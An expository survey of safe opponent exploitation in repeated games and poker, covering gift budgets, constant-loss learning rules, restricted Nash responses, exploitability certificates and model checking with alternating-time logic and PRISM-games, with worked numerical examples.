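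Chakraborty and Stone's main advance is a rule that learns faster. They tested it in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma against two opponents who defect whenever the agent has defected in the last five rounds. With an upper limit of ten rounds on the opponents' memory, there are 8¹⁰ possible histories, more than a billion, and the earlier rule by Powers and colleagues had to sample every one that could occur. The new rule needs to sample only histories as long as the opponents' actual memory. It found the right length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by round 16,000. When the opponents acted at random half the time, it needed about 30,000 rounds.

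No learner can do well against every opponent. An opponent might cooperate until the agent first defects and then defect forever, so the agent would permanently lose the opponent's cooperation by testing how it reacts to defection. Never defecting doesn't solve this, because another opponent might cooperate until the agent first cooperates and then defect forever. Chakraborty and Stone exclude opponents who permanently punish exploration, while Powers and colleagues guarantee only the best payoff still available after the learning period.

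Chakraborty and Stone also corrected the safety guarantee after the paper appeared, because they found that their agent could settle on a model of an opponent outside the target class and keep earning less than its safety level. The revised agent periodically checks its average payoff and plays its maximin strategy long enough to bring the average back up.

Playing the maximin strategy may not recover the agent's losses, since it may earn no more than the safety level from then on and so only spread the loss over more rounds. Chakraborty and Stone use a tolerance of 0.1 in their experiments, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With that tolerance, an agent could fall 100,000 short of the safety level in total after a million rounds and still satisfy the condition, so a designer who cares about the total needs a stricter rule.

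### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives such a rule for two-player zero-sum games. The agent's expected total never falls below what it would get by earning the value of the game in every round. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit its opponent under such a strict condition. They disproved their own conjecture by identifying what they call gifts. An opponent makes a gift when its play is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. The agent then earns more than the value of the game and can risk the surplus without breaking the guarantee.

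Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1 against an opponent that sometimes fails to show a hand in time and forfeits the round. The value of the game is 0, and the agent secures it by playing each hand a third of the time. The agent believes the opponent favours rock, so it would like to play paper, but paper loses 1 to scissors. It may therefore play paper only when its budget, the surplus it has built up so far, is at least 1.

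| Round | Budget before | Agent plays | Opponent plays | Agent's expected payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Even mix | Forfeits | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Paper | Rock | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | Even mix | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The agent would have kept winning every round if the opponent had kept playing rock. Instead, the opponent set a trap in round 4, and the agent was slow to notice. The agent's total is still 0, the amount it could guarantee, but it risked and lost the gift from round 1, which an agent that always played the even mix would have kept.

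The agent has to base its budget on expected payoffs, not actual winnings. Suppose the opponent always plays scissors. If the agent plays the even mix in the first round, it wins 1 by luck a third of the time. If it treated that 1 as a gift, it would switch to paper in the second round and lose it again. It also loses 1 in the first round a third of the time, and it wouldn't win that back. Over the two rounds it would lose a third of a stake on average.

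In poker, the agent sees how its opponent played one hand but not what it would have done with other cards. The agent therefore assumes the opponent would have played perfectly everywhere else, and adds to its budget only the smallest gift consistent with what it saw. Choosing how to spend the budget is also harder. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, reports that opponent models have had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) states that most methods either protect the agent from deceptive opponents or cope with errors in the agent's opponent model, but not both. A bad model can waste the whole budget, but it can't take the agent below its guarantee.

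In large poker games, the agent has only an approximate equilibrium to start from. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts against the worst payoff of the agent's starting strategy. In the hostile provider game, suppose this strategy picks each provider half the time, which earns 3.5 if the opponent picks fast and 4 if it picks slow. Each time the opponent picks slow, the agent's budget rises by 0.5, enough to pick fast with certainty for one round. The exact equilibrium earns 3.6 against both actions, so starting from it would never produce a gift. The weaker starting strategy gives the agent more room to exploit its opponent only because it guarantees 0.1 less per round. Li and Huang, by contrast, compute the worst case of each new strategy before the agent plays it.

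Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where nobody forfeits, has no gifts either. Every hand is a best response to the even mix, so an agent that refuses all risk cannot exploit even an opponent who always plays rock. An older rule that Jeary and Turrini describe permits some risk by adding a small allowance to the budget every round, for example 1/t in round t. These allowances add up to about 14.4 over a million rounds, and the agent's expected loss can't exceed that sum. But this limit grows with the length of the match, and an agent that uses its budget badly may win nothing.

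### A constant loss for winnings that keep growing

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a learning rule for symmetric zero-sum games, in which the two players have the same options and the value is 0. The rule's winnings against a fixed weak opponent grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds, and its loss stays below a fixed constant however long the match is. A standard low-regret rule also wins in proportion to T against a fixed weak opponent, but it may lose on the order of √T against a strong one. The minimax strategy loses nothing on average but may also win nothing.

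The agent sees only its own result in each round, not what its other actions would have earned. Researchers already knew how to exploit weak opponents while keeping a guarantee when the agent sees both. The difference hardly matters in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who knows the rules can work out the opponent's hand from the result. It matters in poker, or for an agent that knows its safe strategy but not the full table of payoffs.

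In each round, the algorithm follows a standard learner with probability α and the safe strategy otherwise. α starts at 1/R, where R is an upper bound on the learner's regret over the whole match. The algorithm uses its results to estimate how well each action would have done, giving more weight to the results of actions it rarely tries. Once another strategy has, by these estimates, beaten the safe one by more than 2R, the algorithm starts a new phase by doubling α and restarting the learner.

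While α is 1/R, the agent can fall at most 1 behind the safe strategy. As α doubles in later phases, it can fall at most 2, 4, 8 and so on behind. But it leaves a phase only when it is ahead in that phase by at least the amount it was risking. Before it risks 8, it has therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so its total loss can't exceed 1. As in Ganzfried and Sandholm's method, earlier gains cover later risks, but here the agent starts by risking 1 of its own, so it doesn't have to wait for a gift.

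These figures assume that the gap between the best and worst result is 1. In rock-paper-scissors it is 2, so the agent's expected loss is at most two stakes, whether the match has a thousand rounds or a billion. This is far less than the effect of luck, which typically moves the total by about 800 stakes over a million rounds.

The agent can take a long time to exploit a weak opponent. With the settings in the proof, R is about 4,400 for a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors, so at first the agent follows its learner about once in 4,400 rounds. Even if the opponent always plays rock, each phase lasts nearly 18,000 rounds, and the agent needs 13 phases, or about 230,000 rounds, to abandon the safe strategy completely. After that it soon wins almost every round. In a match of 1,000 rounds, under the same formulas, the agent would follow the safe strategy at least 98% of the time and win at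 most about ten stakes.

The algorithm did better in tests than these settings suggest. Müller and colleagues ran 1,000-round matches of Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one-dollar stakes. Against an opponent who bluffed with every jack, the equilibrium strategy won nothing extra. The algorithm matched the equilibrium strategy for a while and then won about as fast as a pure learner, without the learner's early losses. Against an opponent who played at random a fifth of the time, the algorithm did only slightly better than the equilibrium strategy. They repeated each experiment only five times, so small differences mean little.

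The proof requires a safe strategy that plays every action with probability at least δ, which is 1/3 in rock-paper-scissors. Otherwise the agent can't try the missing actions without extra risk. Tor Lattimore proved earlier that if the safe strategy is a single action, an agent that never falls more than a constant behind it must, in some environments, miss out on gains proportional to T. If the safe strategy leaves out only some actions, as in Kuhn poker, the agent can run the algorithm on the actions it does use. The agent then keeps its guarantee but learns to exploit only the mistakes that those actions can punish.

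The agent also learns more slowly when the safe strategy rarely uses some actions, and Müller and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this entirely. Suppose the safe strategy uses an action 1% of the time, and the action is either slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative. If it is worse, an agent that tries it much more often than 1% of the time loses more than a constant amount. If it is better, an agent that doesn't try it more often takes too long to find out. Any rule that keeps its loss to a constant must therefore have a regret of at least about √(T/δ) in some cases, while the algorithm's regret is at most about √T/δ. These bounds are close for rock-paper-scissors but differ by a factor of about ten when δ is 1%.

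The same guarantee holds outside zero-sum games. In the original provider game, the safety-level strategy uses both providers, so δ is 0.4. The constant is 4 because payoffs range from 2 to 6. Over T rounds, the agent is guaranteed an expected total of at least 3.6T − 4 whatever its neighbour does. If the neighbour always picks slow, the agent's average approaches 6 in a long match.

These winnings depend on the opponent's mistakes being independent of what the agent does. An opponent that watches the agent's play can return to its minimax strategy as soon as the agent starts to win. The agent still loses no more than the constant, but it is not guaranteed any further gains. Müller and colleagues leave open how much an agent can win from adaptive opponents in zero-sum games.

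### Steering a learner that has no regret

In general-sum games, an opponent that knows the learning rule can steer the learner as well as avoid mistakes of its own, as Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (2019). Many standard learners mostly pick whichever action has the best total payoff so far, so the opponent can steer them by influencing those totals. In the following game, the learner's payoff is listed first.

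| | Opponent picks left | Opponent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner picks top** | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Learner picks middle** | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| **Learner picks bottom** | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

Suppose the opponent picks left for 1,000 rounds and then right for 1,000 rounds. In the first half, top has the best total, so the learner picks it and earns 100. In the second half, middle is the best reply, but it starts with a total of −1,000. The learner keeps picking top for about 100 rounds, until it has lost the 100 it earned, and then switches to bottom, whose total is 0. Middle doesn't catch up until the end, so the learner picks bottom for 900 rounds and earns nothing, while the opponent collects 1,800.

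The learner has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole match. Yet it could have earned 1,000 in the second half by picking middle. The opponent gained by changing its behaviour at the right time. If the opponent had kept to one mix of actions throughout, it could have earned at most 0 against a learner playing a best response.

A learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low, which is a stricter standard than low ordinary regret. Swap regret compares each action the learner used with the alternatives, counting only the rounds in which it picked that action. In the example, middle would have earned 900 in the rounds when the learner picked bottom, so its swap regret is 900 even though its ordinary regret is 0. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that if a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the opponent's average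 payoff can't end up above what it could get by committing to a fixed mix. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Schneider found that for some of the most common low-regret rules, another rule does at least as well against every self-interested opponent and much better against some. They also found that no rule improves in this way on one with low swap regret.

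In a long match, steering can't push even an ordinary low-regret learner's average payoff far below its safety level, because regret compares the learner's payoff with that of every fixed strategy, including the one that guarantees the safety level. In the example, the learner got its safety level of 0, and the opponent took only the gains above it. Low swap regret doesn't always protect those gains either. In Chicken, an opponent can dare in every round, and a learner with low swap regret will learn to yield and accept its safety level of 1.

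## Certificates computed before each strategy is played

The learning rules described so far limit an agent's losses by controlling how often, or how far, it departs from a safe strategy. In a small two-player zero-sum game, an agent can also calculate each new strategy's worst-case expected loss before playing it. This certificate is an upper bound on the agent's expected loss against any opponent, even one that knows the strategy.

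### A worst case worked out by hand

In a very small poker game, both players put 1 chip in the pot, and the agent draws a high or a low card with equal probability. The opponent can't see the card. The agent either folds and loses its chip or bets another chip. If it bets, the opponent either folds and loses its own chip or calls by adding another. After a call, the agent wins 2 chips with a high card and loses 2 with a low one.

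Suppose the agent always bets with a high card and bluffs with half of its low cards. To find the opponent's best response, we hold this strategy fixed and calculate the opponent's expected payoff from each of its two actions.

| Agent's card and action | Probability | Opponent's payoff if it folds to bets | Opponent's payoff if it calls bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, bets | 1/2 | −1 | −2 |
| Low, bets | 1/4 | −1 | 2 |
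| Low, folds | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | −1/2 | −1/4 |

Calling is better, so a best-responding opponent loses 1/4 of a chip per hand. If the agent bluffed with a third of its low cards instead, both columns would average −1/3. That is the best the agent can do, so the value of the game is 1/3. Bluffing with half of its low cards guarantees only 1/4, so its exploitability is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The opponent can't tell whether the agent holds a high or low card, so it has to respond to both in the same way. If the calculation let it fold to high cards and call low ones, the opponent would appear to win 1/4 per hand, and the agent's strategy would look much worse than it is.

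A computer does the same in larger games. It works backwards from the ends of the game tree, averaging over the cards and the fixed strategy's actions, and picks the opponent's best action in each situation the opponent can recognise. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method, which visits every state of the game once.

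### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response, a strategy for playing against an opponent who follows the agent's model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a random draw only the opponent sees. With probability p, the players enter a copy of the original game in which the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise they enter an unrestricted copy. Any program that finds equilibria can solve this larger game, and the agent's strategy in the equilibrium is the restricted Nash response.

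To see how p trades gain against exposure, suppose the players now play the small poker game at two tables, with each hand equally likely to be at either. According to the agent's model, the opponent calls 40% of bets at the red table and 10% at the blue one. An equilibrium opponent would call two-thirds of bets at each table, so the agent would like to bluff more at both, especially the blue one.

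When p is low, the free part of the opponent's play can make up for the missing calls, so the agent keeps to its equilibrium strategy. At the blue table, 0.1p + (1 − p) falls below 2/3 at p = 0.37, and the agent then switches to bluffing with every low card. At the red table, the same change happens at p = 0.56.

| Value of p | Where the agent always bluffs | Gain per hand if the model is right | Exploitability |
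|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| 0.37 to 0.56 | Blue table | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Above 0.56 | Both tables | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The first 0.17 of exposure yields twice as much gain as the second, because the agent exploits the opponent's worst habit first. A simpler compromise is to toss a coin before each hand and play either the equilibrium strategy or the full best response. That also has an exploitability of 0.17, but it gains only 0.21. Johanson and Bowling (2009) point out in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that with such mixtures, gain can only increase linearly with exposure.

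Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. Let v be the value of the game and ε the exploitability of the response. The response earns only v − ε against the free part of the opponent's play. A rival strategy that is no more exploitable earns at least v − ε against the same free play. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better against the two combined. But the restricted Nash response is a best response to that combination, so no such rival exists.

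The idea was tested in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. The table gives winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for three strategies that each played a weak program called A60 and seven other programs. A player that folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average over all eight | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
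| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The best response to A60 lost to every other program. A60 was more exploitable than a program that folds every hand, yet it beat all the best responses that the researchers computed against six of the other programs.

The theorem assumes that the model is accurate, and Johanson and Bowling found that restricted Nash responses can do badly when it isn't. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Even a million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless, because many situations never came up and the model had to use a default action there. Their remedy, the data biased response, sets p separately for each decision according to how much evidence supports the model there.

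### From a suspected weakness to a certified strategy

Li and Huang combine restricted responses with an exact check in an agent that adapts while it plays. Their main test game is Leduc hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent's exploitability budget is usually 0.15 chips per hand.

The agent first looks for ways the opponent deviates from equilibrium. Few situations recur often enough to study separately, so the agent groups similar ones, such as those in which the opponent holds a pair and faces a raise, and tracks 30 action frequencies. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one look at the data, but an agent that checks repeatedly will eventually mistake chance variation for a deviation. Li and Huang therefore use wider intervals that remain valid under repeated checks, with a false-alarm probability of at most 5% across all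 30 frequencies. The agent treats a deviation as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.

The agent then builds a cautious model of the opponent. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in one group of situations, and the interval for this opponent's folding rate runs from 55% to 75%. The smallest deviation that fits the interval is 25 percentage points, so the model adds that much to the equilibrium folding rate in each of those situations. Where the agent has not confirmed a deviation, the model assumes equilibrium play.

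Next, the agent computes a restricted response to the model, applying p at each decision instead of once per hand. It then discards the model and computes a full best response to the candidate strategy in the original game. If the candidate's exploitability is within the budget, the agent can try a higher p, up to two steps at a time. Otherwise, it tries a lower one. It plays the best candidate that passed, unchanged, until the next checkpoint, because changing the strategy after the check, even by mixing in a little of another one, would invalidate the certificate. An 800-hand match has six checkpoints, the first after 40 hands.

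A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gain but can't make it exceed its budget. In the two-table game, an agent with a budget of 0.2 could bluff with every low card at the blue table. If the opponent there actually calls every bet, the agent earns 0.17 per hand less than the value of the game. That is the largest shortfall any opponent could cause, and the agent knew the figure before it played. The limit also holds if the opponent changes its behaviour halfway through, because the statistical test's assumption of a fixed opponent affects only which candidates the agent tries.

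The budget applies to every hand, so over 800 hands the agent could lose 120 chips in expectation. The gift method is stricter because it lets the agent risk only what the opponent has already given away.

### What the agent gained and risked

Li and Huang tested six rules against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, with ten 800-hand matches per opponent. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium almost everywhere. The table leaves out pure equilibrium play, which gains nothing by definition. Gains are in chips per hand over the last fifth of each match.

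| Rule | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.034 | Not certified |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The certified agent gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule. That rule tries exploiting a suspected weakness on a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only once the trial winnings prove a profit. It is a weak competitor, though, because it never switched against any of the 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations, and it lost money to three opponents by continuing its trials indefinitely.

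The comparison with the coin toss is more informative because both rules used the same model and gained about the same, but the coin toss was almost 14 times as exploitable. A best response to a nearly correct player is extreme because it always picks one action, even where several are almost equally good. Playing it half the time still exposes the agent to about half the damage.

Most of the safety in this test came from the restricted response. With p fixed at 0.5 and no budget, the agent was no more exploitable than with the budget enforced, and it gained nearly as much. But nobody could have known beforehand that 0.5 would be safe. On a subset of six opponents, fixing p at 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget.

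Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in Leduc, in a larger version with five card ranks, and in a small game of Liar's Dice. In every hand, the agent's expected loss stayed within its certificate, allowing 0.005 for numerical error. One opponent recomputed an exact best response whenever the agent changed strategy. In Leduc, the agent's worst expected loss against it was 0.063 per hand, exactly as certified, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.79. Against another opponent, which showed a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it, the certified agent lost 0.009 per hand and the unbudgeted one lost 1.25. Since the guarantee follows from the definition of a best response, the audit is mainly a test for programming errors.

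The agent's main weakness is that it often lacks the evidence to act. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands of Leduc provide only 40 to 155 per group. In five-rank Leduc, the agent confirmed a deviation in none of 12 opponents after 800 hands, one after 2,400 and four after 5,000. It gained an average of 0.007 chips per hand over the longest matches, while a perfect response would have earned 0.38. Three other opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.30 chips per hand, but in a situation so rare that the agent gained nothing in 800 hands.

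### Adapting without an exact check

Learning programs can exploit opponents without certifying anything. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network that gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play against 12 Leduc opponents. Most of this gain came from one reckless opponent, and the average over the other 11 was 0.041. Against an opponent that called slightly too often, the network did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy. It also lost 0.05 more than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium player, which Caen and colleagues count as near-equilibrium safety. But an equilibrium player doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses, so this loss doesn't measure the worst case.

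Other programs limit a quantity that is easier to control than exploitability. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a budget for how far its action probabilities may move from a reference strategy over a whole session. The agent saves part of the budget for better opportunities later. In Leduc it gained 0.072 against weak opponents with an exploitability of 0.026, while a restricted Nash response gained 0.041 with an exploitability of 0.058.

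The budget guarantees much less than these good results suggest. If a session's winnings lie between −U and U, a budget of B limits the expected loss relative to the reference strategy to U√(2B). Even a budget of 0.02 allows an expected loss of up to a fifth of U. Hu and colleagues therefore measure exploitability separately.

### Learning from hands the opponent folds

In poker, the agent usually doesn't see what its opponent folded. Suppose an opponent receives strong and weak hands equally often and folds to 30% of bets. It might fold 60% of its weak hands and none of its strong ones, or 30% of each. The betting record is the same in both cases, although the best replies may differ. The hands shown at the end don't reveal which case is true, because they never include a folded hand. Guo (2026) proves in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that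 collecting more of this data can make an agent more confident in a wrong estimate.

The agent can estimate how many weak hands the opponent folded by counting the ones that reach a showdown. In 1,000 hands, this opponent should hold about 500 weak ones. If every hand it doesn't fold reaches a showdown and 200 weak hands appear there, it must have folded about 300. But the agent has to play on to the showdown without giving the opponent another chance to fold, and it can lose chips by doing so. Guo asks how much an agent can learn this way while keeping its worst-case expected payoff within a fixed amount of its starting strategy's.

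He defines the safe observation capacity of a situation as the most often the agent can steer play there within the budget. A linear program computes it. Under conditions that Guo spells out, the number of hands needed to estimate an action's probability to within ε is roughly proportional to

1 / (capacity × probability that the opponent gets there and doesn't fold × ε²).

Halving the error takes four times as many hands. If the starting strategy never reaches the situation, capacity is proportional to the budget while the budget is small, so halving it doubles the number of hands needed.

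Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of a simplified hold'em game, against an opponent that folded too often in the final round. After a million hands with a budget of 0.5 chips per hand, the agent could certify a gain of 0.692 chips per hand, compared with 0.485 from the betting record alone. Its true gain was 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 for any strategy within the budget. In a separate test, the opponent folded the wrong hands, but its betting record matched equilibrium play exactly, so the record alone could never reveal the error. The agent detected the error through safe experiments in all 30 runs and raised no false alarms in 30 control runs.

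The budget holds against any opponent, but the certified gain assumes that the opponent keeps the same strategy for all million hands. The budget is also large for a game with an ante of 1 chip. With a budget of 0.1, the certified gain was 0.271, compared with 0.174 from the betting record.

### Where exact certificates run out

All of these certificates bound expected winnings, which can differ greatly from actual winnings, so an agent that must avoid a losing streak needs a different guarantee. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at about 6 bets. Over 1,000 hands, luck typically moves the total by about 190 bets, while an exploitability of 0.1 bets per hand lowers expected winnings by at most 100 bets.

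The certificates also require a two-player zero-sum game, because the opponent's best response is the agent's worst case only in such games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) offers a weaker certificate for three or more players. Large poker programs compute a full strategy in advance and refine parts of it during play. The certificate limits how much a refinement can raise the best-response gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone. In three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc, a standard refinement method raised the gap by more than 0.02 in 29% of cases in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc. The certificate check rejected every such refinement and accepted 41% of all refinements in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc.

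However, the best-response gap doesn't measure the agent's own safety, as one of their two-player examples shows. The other player can either end the game and take 1 from the agent, or continue. If it continues, the agent chooses between a draw and winning 1. Suppose the other player plans to continue and the agent plans to draw. Either could gain 1 by deviating, so the gap is 1. If the agent switches to winning, it earns more and its worst case is still −1. But the other player could now gain 2 by ending the game, so the gap doubles, and the check would reject a change that can't hurt the agent. The gap can also be small when the agent is at risk of a large loss, because it doesn't measure what the agent loses if other players deviate.

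The size of the game tree is the hardest limit to overcome. A full check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, far less than the 6.6 seconds needed to compute the restricted response. But limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and the standard method would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues made exact checks possible by grouping states that look the same to an onlooker and reusing calculations within each group. Even so, checking more than three dozen strategies took ten years of processor time, or about three months each, which is too long for any agent to do between hands. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

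Designers can compute exploitability in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical, as the 2007 tests of restricted Nash responses did. But a strategy could lose more than that figure to an opponent who distinguishes between those hands.

### Approximate checks in larger games

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed how much an opponent can win when it has access to the strategy it is playing against. The attacking program, called local best response, uses that strategy to calculate the probability of each hand its opponent might hold, then takes the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. In that year's computer poker competition, fewer than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs. Yet the attack won several big blinds per hand from every competition program tested, including two of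 those three, while folding every hand would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

The attack is a legal way to play, so on average it can't win more than a perfect best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the true figure may be much higher. Against a player who always calls, a perfect response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. The attack won 34 when it could bet from the first round and 49 when it had to wait until the third. When it could only fold or call, it won nothing, even though its opponent was just as exploitable.

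*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces this rule of thumb with an attacker that learns by search and trial and error. Other researchers have since used this approach to find weaknesses in trained agents. The attacker's results converge to the exact exploitability in small games but are only lower bounds in large ones, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges for its own agent, which plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers and reports the most successful. It also marks any result in which the attacker earns less than the strategy earns against itself, a clear sign that the search has failed.

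A certificate needs an upper bound on the agent's losses, so an approximate attack can rule out a strategy but can't certify it. Hu and colleagues test their adaptive agent with one such attack, local best response, in a simplified no-limit game. The attack won 0.034 big blinds per hand from the agent and 0.043 from its reference strategy. The agent's smaller loss is encouraging, but a stronger attack might reverse the order.

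## Model checking what agents can enforce

When an attack on a strategy fails, a better attack might still succeed. If the system has finitely many states, a model checker can determine whether any attack would succeed, because it accounts for every state. The user supplies a model, which lists the states and the possible moves between them, and a property, such as "two trains are never on the same track". The program then works out which states satisfy the property. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s, and engineers use it to find errors in chips and control software.

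Early model checkers could establish that something happens in every run of a system, or in at least one. An agent among other agents usually needs to know something in between, which is what it can ensure whatever the others do. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman illustrate this with a protocol that lets several processors share memory. Engineers had checked that no processor could permanently lose access to a memory cell. But their formula required only that there always be some run in which the processor gets access, and that run might require all the other processors to cooperate.

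Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the stronger requirement. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do. As in the definition of the safety level, the group commits first and the others respond.

### A train at a level crossing

Alur and colleagues use a small system with two agents, a train and the controller of a crossing gate.

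| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Away | Train | Away, Waiting |
| Waiting for permission | Controller | Waiting, Cleared, Away |
| Cleared to enter | Train | Crossing, Away |
| Crossing | Controller | Crossing, Away |

Suppose a car has broken down on the crossing, and the controller wants to keep the train off it forever. The algorithm starts with all the states in which the train is not on the crossing. It then repeatedly removes any state from which the controller can't guarantee that the next state is also in the set. A state therefore stays in the set if the controller moves there and at least one next state is in the set, or if the train moves there and every next state is in the set.

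| Round | States still in the set | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Away, Waiting, Cleared | Crossing violates the condition |
| 2 | Away, Waiting | From Cleared, the train can enter |
| 3 | Away, Waiting | No change, so the algorithm stops |

The controller can therefore keep the train out if the train starts in Away or Waiting, by never clearing it to enter. The final set is a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. The algorithm always reaches one, since every earlier round removes at least one state.

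To find the states from which an agent can ensure that something eventually happens, the algorithm adds states instead. If the goal is for the train to get onto the crossing, the algorithm starts with Crossing and adds Cleared, from which the train can enter. It doesn't add Waiting, because the controller can refuse. The train and the controller together can get the train onto the crossing from any state.

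Assumptions about the controller can change this result. If the controller must eventually grant permission to a train that keeps asking, the train can get onto the crossing by asking again after every refusal. Assuming only that the controller can't leave a request pending forever isn't enough, because the controller can still refuse every time.

The train and the controller take turns. When agents move at the same time, ATL can understate what they can guarantee, because its strategies don't randomise. In the provider game, an agent can enforce a payoff of 3 by picking fast, but by randomising it can guarantee an expected payoff of 3.6, its safety level.

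### Adding chance and payoffs

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended a tool called PRISM-games to systems in which agents move simultaneously and chance affects the result. A typical query is

⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤10 goal].

The answer is the highest probability that robot 1 can guarantee, whatever the other robot does, of reaching its goal within 10 steps without crashing first. U stands for "until".

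PRISM-games answers such queries by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. One of the paper's examples is small enough to solve by hand. Two users share a radio channel, and each has enough battery for one transmission. A user who transmits alone succeeds. Suppose each succeeds half the time if both transmit at once. User 1 wants to get its message through, and we assume user 2 wants to stop it.

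With one step left, user 1 has to transmit, user 2 transmits too, and user 1 succeeds with probability 1/2. With two steps left, user 1's chances of success are as follows.

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 transmits** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **User 1 waits** | 1 | 1/2 |

The bottom-left entry is 1 because user 2 has emptied its battery, so user 1 can transmit alone in the next step. The bottom-right entry is 1/2, the one-step value just calculated. User 1's best strategy is to transmit with probability 1/2, which guarantees 3/4. With three steps left, 3/4 replaces 1/2 in the bottom-right cell, and the guarantee rises to 5/6.

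With n steps, the guarantee is 1 − 1/(2n). User 1 can secure it by choosing one of the n steps at random, since user 2 can interfere in only one of them.

PRISM-games does this for every state of a model. In each round, it builds a small zero-sum game for each state from the previous round's values, averaged over chance events, and solves the game as a linear program. This calculation is exact if a query limits the number of steps. Otherwise, the program repeats it until the values hardly change, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

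The error can be much larger than the last change in the values. With unlimited time, user 1's guarantee approaches 1. If a program stopped when two successive values differed by less than a millionth, it would stop after about 707 rounds and report 0.9993, an error about 700 times as large as that tolerance. PRISM-games can avoid this error by first looking for states whose value is exactly 1, but this doesn't help in every slow case. An underestimate is harmless for a probability of success, but value iteration also approaches the probability of a crash from below, so it can make a system look safer than it is.

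### The provider game as a query

To put the provider game to PRISM-games, a user defines two players with the actions fast and slow and lists the first agent's payoffs:

```
rewards "speed1"
  [fast1,fast2] true : 3;
  [fast1,slow2] true : 6;
  [slow1,fast2] true : 4;
  [slow1,slow2] true : 2;
endrewards
```

The query for the safety level is then

```
<<agent>> R{"speed1"}max=? [ C<=1 ]
```

where R stands for expected reward and C<=1 means that the reward accumulates over one step. With only one step, value iteration solves a single linear program, and the answer is 3.6.

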